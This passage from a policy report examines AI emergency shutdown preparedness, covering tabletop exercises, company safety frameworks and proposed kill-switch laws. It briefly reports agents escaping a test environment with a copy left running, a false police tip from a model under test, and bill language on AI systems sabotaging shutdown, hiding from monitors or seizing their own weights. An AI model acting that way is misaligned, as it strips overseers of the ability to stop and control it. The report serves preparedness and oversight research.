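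A facilitator can recover some of this by asking which number a participant would dial and having someone look it up. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies for advice on running exercises well and identified the choice and training of facilitators as one of the main themes. Choosing and training facilitators well probably matters more for an AI shutdown than for a flood, because a facilitator who does not know how agents work will accept the claim that revoking a customer's key ends everything the agent was doing, including the payments it has scheduled.

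### CISA's two exercises in 2024

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024, the date given in Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and other companies, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. They discussed how they would respond to a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system and what they would tell one another.

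CISA held another exercise later that year, this time with companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the participants tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents. CISA published the final version in January 2025. It mainly covers the information companies can voluntarily give the agency and what the agency does with it.

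Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* credits the later exercise with making the playbook practical. Cisco took part, so it could judge whether the text made sense to the people who would use it. A discussion is a good way to test that, but it shows little about whether the information would arrive in time, because everyone who needed it was already in the room.

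Joseph T. Lucas, in the blog post *Thoughts*, called the June exercise valuable but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to discuss usefully. Organisers should ask what specific fact each party lacks and what would persuade another party to share it. In an emergency shutdown, for example, a developer that wants a cloud provider to withdraw a model needs to know which of the provider's customers are running it, but the provider may regard its customer list as confidential. Lawyers for the two companies could settle this in an afternoon beforehand, but would struggle to do so during an emergency.

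In both exercises, the AI system was mainly the target of an attack, so the participants had less reason to discuss what they would do if the system itself were the danger and they had to shut it down everywhere at once.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, runs the largest programme. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports running hundreds of simulations on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most or all intellectual tasks. RAND's Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction, and counts participants' "moments of hesitation" among the useful results. Each report on the programme, starting with *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers repeated runs of one scenario.

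A scenario called Robot Insurgency comes closest to an emergency shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Fifty people took part in total, of whom 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former US officials, including seven from the most senior ranks.

Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and the facilitator played the national security adviser. In the scenario, a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The participants had to decide what to recommend. A week later in the story, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that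 nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down the machines that might be infected but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most at risk or whether anyone could switch off only those. They would have needed help from the companies that built and operated the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines, because a compromised machine might ignore a software command. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications that officials would use to coordinate the response.

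Participants' other choices depended on who they thought was responsible. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but to get China's help with containment if a rogue AI had. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that would be right in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Nuclear operators use the same reasoning when they follow symptom-based procedures before they have a diagnosis.

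The fact that all four groups wanted to shut down digital systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers' outline of the first turn already listed this as an option. The groups' doubts about feasibility are more informative, because the outline did not suggest them. But these doubts came from officials and analysts, and nobody in the groups represented the companies that would have to carry out the shutdown, so a claim that it was impossible or easy would have gone unchallenged.

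Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in a report titled *Infinite Potential*, ran a biological scenario called Viral Uplift ten times with 119 participants. In it, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to design, and several countries and groups race to acquire similar weapons. One of the main disputes was whether to restrict AI models or go after the people misusing them. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance, which makes sense because switching off the model at that point might prevent another virus but wouldn't stop the one already spreading. An organiser who wants to rehearse a shutdown has to start the scenario earlier, when stopping the model could still avert most of the harm.

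### FlowGPT and the national champion

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions of 15 to 20 officials who played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers' government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second half, a competitor released a model with the same abilities, few safeguards and downloadable weights.

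The decision to stop is harder in this scenario than in most, because ministers who acted against FlowGPT would have to admit their own failure and damage a company they had promoted. A government in this position has a motive to find the evidence inconclusive. Stopping a system often does political as well as financial damage, and a threshold based only on lost revenue leaves out the political part.

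The participants also lacked a trustworthy way to assess the model and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. They had no agreed criteria for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Their priorities afterwards included agreeing on escalation thresholds in advance and being able to evaluate AI risks independently. RAND's earlier study of developers' frameworks also criticized the lack of clear triggers, and the exercises give that criticism some practical support.

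In the first half of the exercise, the government had some leverage over a single developer. Once anyone could download the competitor's model weights, the government had nobody to order to stop, and participants turned to protecting vulnerable systems. Organisers could use this two-part design to check whether a group notices that its shutdown plan no longer applies.

### Other exercises and games

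The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, held a tabletop exercise with public safety leaders and federal officials at an emergency operations centre in Fairfax County, Virginia, on 30 January 2025. *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes scenarios in which AI tools of the time, or those expected within 6 to 12 months, interfered with emergency services, causing anything from slower responses to long outages. Participants practised responding to disruption caused by AI. An emergency call centre could use much the same scenario to find out how it would manage if the AI tools it depended on had to be shut down.

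On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation that began with a loss of control of AI, at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants played US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible incident at a leading AI developer. Signs of foreign interference followed, along with the possibility that China had developed AGI. Participants had to judge the intelligence and discuss containment. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every such threat.

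Strategy games cover a longer period. In Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and others developed, teams play governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. In 2024 its facilitators reported on 43 games, focusing mainly on how competition shapes players' choices. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In its games, a participant can play the AI systems. A shutdown exercise would benefit from that role, because the player could look for ways the organisers had not thought of to keep a copy running.

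AI companies hold exercises too but publish little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which fairly describes a tabletop exercise. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes focuses on educating members of Congress, who might legislate quickly after such an event.

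The table covers the exercises that dealt with a particular emergency.

| Exercise | Participants | Steps discussed | Closest approach to a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | Over 50 experts from companies and agencies | Notice, decide | Response to an attack on an AI-enabled system |
| CISA, later in 2024 | AI companies and infrastructure operators | Notice, decide | Use of a draft playbook |
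| Center for AI Policy, January 2025 | Public safety and federal officials | Notice, restore | Keeping emergency services going |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Symposium participants playing US agencies and foreign governments | Notice, decide | Containment of a possible loss of control |
| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | 50 officials and analysts | Notice, decide, carry out, restore | Targeted shutdown, which participants doubted was feasible |
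| Viral Uplift, reported in 2026 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | Decide | Restrictions on AI models |
| FlowGPT, reported in 2026 | 45 to 60 senior European officials | Notice, decide | Action against a state-backed developer |

None of the published accounts describes anyone carrying out or timing a shutdown, even on a replica, and the last two columns do not include confirmation at all. The exercises therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a particular company could stop a particular model, which is understandable because the organisers mostly wanted to learn what governments need. Their most relevant finding is that officials who tried to order a targeted shutdown did not know whom to call or what to ask for.

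### Whether exercises improve a real response

Skryabina and colleagues suggest judging exercises by a model that Donald Kirkpatrick devised for training. It separates four kinds of result: whether participants were satisfied, what they learned, whether they later behaved differently, and whether the organisation performed better. Only the last two matter in an emergency, but satisfaction is much easier to measure because organisers can ask participants to fill in a form as they leave.

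Participants are usually satisfied with tabletop exercises. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after pandemic exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency, though no emergency had yet tested their readiness. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, found that participants gave the exercises their lowest ratings for identifying key gaps, the benefit that a company rehearsing a shutdown would most want. However, countries that had practised together reported that this had helped them in the 2009 influenza pandemic.

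Reviews of the research agree that such evidence is too thin. Skryabina and others published the best-known review in 2017, and Chambers and colleagues took 86 studies from it when searching for studies for their own. A companion paper in 2018 looked at how 64 studies had evaluated their exercises. Chambers and colleagues finally included 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise. The data came mostly from participants' questionnaires, debriefings and the organisers' reflections. One study questioned participants again after one month and six months. Only six of the 15 gave enough detail to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

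Chambers and colleagues wanted advice on design and left out studies that reported only outcomes, so those 15 studies cannot show how rare performance measurements are in the field as a whole. But they do call the effect of exercises on real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research, based on a few studies of hospitals and first responders. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 papers and strongly favors exercises, but also calls for more rigorous evaluation.

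Money is not the main obstacle. The United States spent well over $20 billion on health security from 2002 to the time of *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, which found many anecdotes of improvement and little systematic data. Large emergencies are simply too rare for the usual statistics. The standard formula for comparing two success rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, shows how many cases researchers would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

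*n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

To detect a very large benefit from exercises, such as a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of emergencies that organisations handle well, researchers would need about 90 emergencies at organisations that had practised and about 90 at organisations that had not. With three well-documented AI stops in 2026, researchers will not be able to do this for AI shutdowns for a long time.

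An attack in Manchester gave researchers an unusual opportunity to compare exercises with a real emergency. On 22 March 2017, 108 healthcare staff, mainly commanders, took part in Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop on a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. A week later, Exercise Socrates tested the plan in real time with 187 casualties from a simulated attack on Manchester airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed medical treatment.

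Skryabina and colleagues surveyed healthcare staff who had responded to emergencies, receiving 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester. They also interviewed 21 people. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. They said they knew the plan, were confident in their roles and could help colleagues who had missed the exercises. Several stressed that they had practised recently.

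The study's abstract overstates this finding by calling it "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. The main measures were people's own opinions of their training, roles and performance, three to seven months after the attack. Commanders, whose job includes preparing for emergencies, would probably have felt readier than their colleagues anyway. The study better supports the more modest claim that staff remembered and used a plan they had practised two months earlier. Even that benefit may have come more from Socrates than from Elsa, because Socrates was closer to the real event.

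The Manchester staff practised a new plan twice in eight days and needed it within nine weeks. An engineer at an AI company who discusses a shutdown once, in January, may remember little of it by December, when the on-call list and half of the service have changed.

### Problems found and not fixed

The response to the Manchester attack also repeated a failure that an earlier exercise had revealed. In May 2016, police, fire and ambulance services practised responding to a terrorist attack in a live exercise called Winchester Accord. The police duty officer had too much to do and failed to keep the other services informed. On the night of the bombing, the officer in that role was again overloaded, communication broke down, and the fire service took more than two hours to reach the arena. The public inquiry under John Saunders concluded that the services had not learned from the exercise.

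The best-known American case is the Hurricane Pam exercise of July 2004. FEMA brought more than 250 officials together in Baton Rouge for eight days to plan for an invented storm that flooded New Orleans and drove over a million people from their homes. The planners estimated that the storm would kill more than 60,000 people, and they knew that roughly 100,000 residents had no car. FEMA then postponed follow-up workshops because it was short of money, and the plan for transporting people was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina arrived on 29 August 2005. Tens of thousands of people were still in the city when it flooded.

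Pam helped rescue and medical teams, who later used some arrangements they had worked out in Baton Rouge, such as places to bring and sort survivors. Under US exercise doctrine, it was closer to a workshop than a tabletop, since its main purpose was to write a plan. An exercise can identify the people most likely to be left behind, as Pam did, but finding buses for them required budgets and contracts.

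The UK held Exercise Cygnus, an operations-based exercise, over three days in October 2016, with about 950 participants from national and local government, the health service and other bodies. The scenario began in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The official report found that the country's preparations were not sufficient for such a pandemic, and set out 22 detailed lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had completed work on only eight of them by June 2020. Officials had moved staff to other work, including preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The exercise also led to a draft emergency law, which became a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020.

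The Cygnus scenario began in week seven, so participants never had to decide whether to stop the disease from spreading in the first place, which was the main question in early 2020. A shutdown drill that starts with the order to stop similarly fails to test the decision to give that order.

The eight completed lessons are 36% of the total. If an exercise finds 80% of an organisation's weaknesses and the organisation repairs 36% of those, it fixes about 29% of all its weaknesses. At the same repair rate, an exercise that found every weakness would raise this only to 36%, whereas repairing 80% of what the original exercise found would raise it to 64%. A company that has already held two or three tabletop exercises will therefore usually gain more by finishing the repairs than by commissioning a better scenario.

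Skryabina and colleagues note that health organisations repeatedly identify the same lessons from exercises and real incidents. They distinguish single-loop learning, in which an organisation repairs one fault, from double-loop learning, in which it also questions the policies and assumptions that allowed the fault. For example, if a tabletop exercise showed that an AI company had the wrong phone number for its cloud provider, correcting the number would be single-loop learning. It would be double-loop learning if the company also asked why nobody was responsible for keeping the number correct and looked for others that were out of date.

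### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke offers a harsher explanation for unfinished work. He argues that organisations know from experience what works in familiar emergencies such as house fires, but lack that experience for events that have rarely or never happened. Because they are still under pressure to show that someone is in control, they produce what he calls "fantasy documents", plans whose main effect is to persuade the public, regulators and often the planners themselves that the danger is manageable.

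Clarke's examples include plans for large oil spills in Alaska, evacuation around the Shoreham nuclear plant near New York, and civil defence in a nuclear war. At Shoreham, local government refused to take part, so the electricity company proposed that its own employees direct traffic. The planners usually supported such ideas by comparing the unknown event with a familiar one, such as nuclear war with a very large natural disaster. Clarke does not accuse them of lying. A convincing response plan does harm because it helps an organisation win approval for a risk it might otherwise not be allowed to take.

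This applies closely to AI emergencies. Very few companies have had to stop a widely used model, and comparing the task to unplugging a machine makes it sound familiar. Tabletop exercises can add to the illusion, because a group that reaches a successful outcome in discussion may leave more confident in a shutdown mechanism that nobody has tested. A company can truthfully tell a regulator that it holds preparedness exercises without saying what went wrong in any of them. The preparation for Congress that Curi reports may be sensible, but it would not help an engineer find copies of a model that are still running.

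An untested plan is more likely than an exercise to give false reassurance, because it can stay convincing for years, whereas an exercise gives people a chance to notice that the plan does not work. Participants in Robot Insurgency came away openly doubtful that the government could shut anything down, and Cygnus led to an official finding that the UK was not ready. However, the British government kept the Cygnus report unpublished until October 2020, so the public may not learn about the problems an exercise reveals.

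Defenders of tabletop exercises can also argue that they are cheap. A two-hour session with twelve people takes 24 hours of working time, or $4,800 at $200 an hour, plus the organisers' preparation. It might reveal a wrong phone number that would have delayed a shutdown by an hour in an emergency causing $100 million of harm an hour. The session would then pay for itself if the chance of that emergency is above roughly 1 in 20,000. If the company fixes only 36% of the problems it finds, the threshold rises to about 1 in 7,600, which is still very low. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security, but not among the ten most important.

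Tabletop exercises also help people make contacts in other organisations. Skryabina and colleagues cite studies in which participants valued the discussion and networking more than anything else in the exercise, and others that link good relationships between organisations to a successful response. An engineer at a developer who has met the night manager of a cloud provider will probably get a quicker answer to an unusual request. But these contacts are lost as people change jobs. If a fifth of staff do so each year, the chance that both people are still in place after two years is 0.8⁴, or 41%. At that rate, a contact made in Reston in June 2024 is now more likely than not to be out of date.

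NHS England requires hospitals to test communications every six months and hold a tabletop exercise every year. Every three years they must also hold a major live exercise and a command-post exercise, in which managers coordinate a response in real time. An AI company would need to hold them more often, but the same mix of exercises would work well. A communications test takes little effort and can catch a wrong phone number before a dozen people gather for a tabletop exercise.

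A company can also use a tabletop exercise to collect predictions that a later drill can test. Before the discussion starts, the facilitator asks each participant to write down how long it would take to reach the person with stop authority, to cut off access and to confirm that no copy is running. If the estimates for the whole stop range from ten minutes to six hours, the group learns before the scenario begins that its members disagree widely about the time needed. The company then records the median estimate in the after-action report, with a date for the drill that will test it. If the group predicted 20 minutes and the drill takes 95, the company knows how far off the estimate was, and it can repeat the comparison the following year.

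## What AI companies promise and what governments require

An AI company that holds a shutdown drill usually does so by choice. The promises developers have made about emergencies and the duties legislators have proposed are of four kinds: having a way to stop the model, testing whether it works, having staff practise using it, and showing the results to someone outside the company. The first is the easiest to meet, since even the retailer whose "disable agent" button missed the second data centre would have complied with a rule that only required a button.

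### Company promises

Most developers' safety frameworks focus on what happens before a release. In February 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks that make the release of a dangerous model depend on adequate safeguards, and Google DeepMind similarly ties safeguards to what a model can do. xAI's framework of August 2025 also covers systems that are already running. The company promised to shut a system down completely if leaving it on would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, and to keep it off until staff had worked out a narrower response. This promise is a useful default, but it does not commit xAI to rehearsing a shutdown.

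OpenAI and Anthropic promised exercises. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 made its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews risks, responsible for calling safety drills, and recommended at least one a year. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to test the response against the business and cultural pressures that make managers delay an expensive stop. Version 2, from April 2025, left the drills out. Fourteen months later, on-call staff misjudged the alert of 27 June. A yearly drill might not have prevented that, especially if every scenario had been an obvious emergency.

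Anthropic's promise came closer to an emergency shutdown. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the company promised to write procedures for several kinds of incident and run exercises on them. One procedure was for a severe jailbreak of a deployed model, and it included cutting off access if nothing else would contain the danger. Version 2.2, from May 2025, retained the promise. The government's demand in June 2026 concerned this kind of jailbreak. Few scenario writers would have thought to include a dispute with the government over whether the danger was real, so the slow withdrawal does not show that exercises failed or never took place.

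Neither company set a pass mark in these policies, such as a maximum shutdown time, or promised to publish exercise results. An outsider therefore could not tell from the policies whether a drill had taken place or how it went.

Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has been revising its separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The changes address gaps that the incident exposed: when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The 30-minute rule for severe alerts is part of the same effort. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists centralised incident response as one of the four parts of the company's plan of action. OpenAI is also building automated tests in which its own models attack the barriers around its test environments. Those tests can show whether agents can escape, but not whether staff can stop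 them afterwards, and the company's public summary of the changes mentions no shutdown drill.

Outsiders did examine the incident. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its account, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. Their work is good evidence about what happened in July, but much weaker evidence about how the next emergency stop would go, because OpenAI has since changed its controls and procedures.

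### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, is the bill that deals most directly with shutdown. It would make the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider a graduated set of responses, from slowing a model to moving its customers to an earlier version. The bill calls these "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023.

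The duties would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. A retailer that rents an AI agent would not be covered. A mid-sized firm that retrains a licensed model would not be covered either, unless the secretary changed the definitions. The bill requires the department to update them every year.

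The secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
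- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Three of these sensibly could justify an order before anyone is hurt. But the list fits the stops of 2026 badly. In June, officials feared that people would misuse a jailbroken model. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses, and a model that obeys a malicious user is not clearly pursuing a goal of its own. In July, the main model involved at OpenAI was an internal research model that the company did not sell, and the bill excludes incidents within "structured testing". Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents broke out of the test, but that argument would take time. Anthropic's false police tip also came from a test. The Act would therefore not clearly have covered any of these three incidents.

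After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the secretary that it had carried out the order. The government would have to verify the shutdown through an audit, an inspection or other technical evidence. This verification requirement is the bill's most useful provision for confirming a shutdown. An inspector with access to server records might have found the copy that OpenAI overlooked in July before the company did.

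However, the audit would come only after a real order, so a hidden fault might not be found until the shutdown was needed. The bill requires no periodic test or drill. The secretary might be able to add one in the yearly rules, reasonably arguing that a company cannot maintain a capability it never checks, but the bill does not require the department to do so. The bill also sets no time limit for a stop. Companies would have to confirm the stop "as soon as practicable", and a company that took two days could argue that it had met that standard.

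The bill's schedule is also awkward because the department would have 90 days to write the binding rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system. Companies could be required to have a shutdown capability for three months before the government described a good one.

Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. A day's fine at the higher rate equals almost 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but about three and a half hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion. The largest developers would lose more by switching off a popular model than by paying the fine, although the government could also go to court.

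A company would commit no violation if it corrected a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it. This clause should encourage honest drills, because an engineer who finds a broken shutdown switch can report it without exposing the company to a fine. But a company that never tests its switch won't discover its defects, so the 30 days never begin. Requiring a yearly test would close most of this loophole and keep the benefit.

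### The FRONTIER Act and other federal plans

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. Because the power would cover internal use, it could have applied to OpenAI's research model.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
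|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | A present or impending risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, through listed kinds of misuse or loss of control |
| Duration | No set limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
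| How the company can object | Petition within 48 hours and a decision within five days; the order stays in force | Expedited hearing at which the secretary must justify the order |
| Highest civil penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are also crimes |
| Routine check | None | Yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework |

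Every order under the FRONTIER Act would have to state its basis, the restrictions it imposes and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic apparently had no clear statement of any of these for the first four hours on 12 June. A standard order form could save more time than a faster shutdown switch, and the government and the company could test the form in a one-afternoon exercise.

The Act would also require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside body with continuing access to their records. If that body concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. In a fast-moving emergency, the developer's own staff would have to act long before that deadline.

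These terms come from an earlier version of the bill. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that sponsors updated it in November, adding civil penalties for near misses and wider incident reporting, and that three other members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with its own emergency power. The article points out that a phrase such as "serious and immediate danger" calls for judgment rather than measurement. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) offers one remedy. Drawing on aviation, the life sciences and nuclear power, it proposes that developers define which events count as incidents before any occur.

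Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The criticism applies more to the FRONTIER Act than to the AI Kill Switch Act, which at least lists the actions a company must be able to perform. Neither act would establish whether a cloud reseller's night staff can also perform those actions.

Voluntary standards may supply some of the missing detail. NIST, the federal standards institute, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation plan to update NIST's guidance on cyberattacks against AI and to write recommendations on responding to AI misuse and malfunctions. Reuters reported that six companies have agreed, under the White House accord of September 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by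 31 January 2027. A requirement to keep dated records of shutdown tests would fit well in those standards, because auditors are used to checking whether a control works as well as whether a policy describes it.

### California's return to the kill switch

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to implement shutdown capabilities before training began and to submit their safeguards to outside audits. The expert report that followed in 2025 did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

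California did pass SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law prescribes no particular standards, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. A developer that writes a yearly shutdown drill into its framework is therefore legally required to run it, but the law doesn't require developers to include one. The FRONTIER Act's audits would work similarly, apart from any minimum requirements the government added. Legal enforcement makes voluntary promises more reliable, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them few and vague.

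Newsom reopened the question on 18 September 2026 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which called for proposals on a tested kill switch by 16 November. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) pointed out that the order did not require a shutoff. One of the four outside experts advising on the response, former White House digital officer Jason Goldman, counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field, in a statement quoted in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

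In recommendations published on 18 November, California proposed that companies develop "verified" protocols for shutting down their models and that officials gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) adds that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut models down, and that the state could order a shutdown when a company refused to contain a system itself.

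Requiring companies to demonstrate that they can shut down an AI system is better than only requiring them to have the capability, because a demonstration requires someone to operate the controls. How much a demonstration proves would depend on details that legislators have yet to settle, such as whether companies must repeat it after software updates, who chooses the time, and whether cloud resellers take part.

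Under the same recommendations, the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that developers no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost. That pressure would matter in a shutdown test, where the auditor may have to report that a client's most visible safety feature did not work.

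California would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it. That is within the current limit but well past the proposed one, although the tip probably would not have counted as a critical incident. Faster reports help officials warn other companies, but they do little to stop the system that caused the incident. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work to put "real shutdown authority into law."

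### Europe, China and the wider picture

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in critical infrastructure, so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. This gives the deployer control over one application, but it does not require the developer of the underlying model to be able to withdraw it from every customer at once. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though this power is more like a product recall than an emergency order.

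The developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, developers also set risk tiers for abilities that no model has yet and estimate when a model might reach them. Exercise organisers could use those estimates to choose scenarios based on abilities that models might have a year from now.

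China has added AI to its existing emergency system, and its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Guidelines issued that September for providers of generative AI divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out measures for four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They want developers to commit in advance to safety measures at set levels of danger, and compare this to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes. Developers would still need to be able to shut systems down, which corresponds to the fire escape in this comparison.

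China also requires operators of critical information infrastructure, under its Cybersecurity Law, to prepare emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents and rehearse them periodically. The requirement does not cover every AI developer, but it shows that a government can require drills without prescribing every scenario.

Shutting down a model used worldwide may require several governments to cooperate, and few seem ready. For *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Their team rated each country on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026.

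| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of risk signals | 16 of 24 |
| Incident response, emergency coordination, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | 6 of 24 |
| Risk mitigation, limits on permissions and control of deployment | 5 of 24 |

As in many company plans, more effort goes into watching for danger than into acting on it. But the figures cannot show how many countries have rehearsed an AI emergency, because the third indicator combines exercises with two other activities. A country might score well for its notification arrangements, and one that holds secret exercises might score badly. The sample is also unrepresentative, with 13 high-income countries and only three lower-middle-income or low-income ones. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh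 recommend permanent contact points, agreed response deadlines and joint exercises, and cite a multinational health exercise that the World Health Organization held in April 2026 as a model.

### What each commitment would prove

The next table sorts the main commitments by the four kinds of duty. It lists only what each commitment explicitly requires, so a company may do more than the table shows.

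| Commitment | Status | Shutdown capability | Test of it | Drill of the people | Evidence for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's draft framework, 2023 | Replaced in 2025 | No | No | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | No results required |
| Anthropic's policy, 2024 | Company promise | Procedures for restricting access | No | Exercises, with no set interval | No results required |
| OpenAI's incident response plan, 2026 | Under revision | Rules on who may stop a run | Tests of isolation only | None mentioned | None mentioned |
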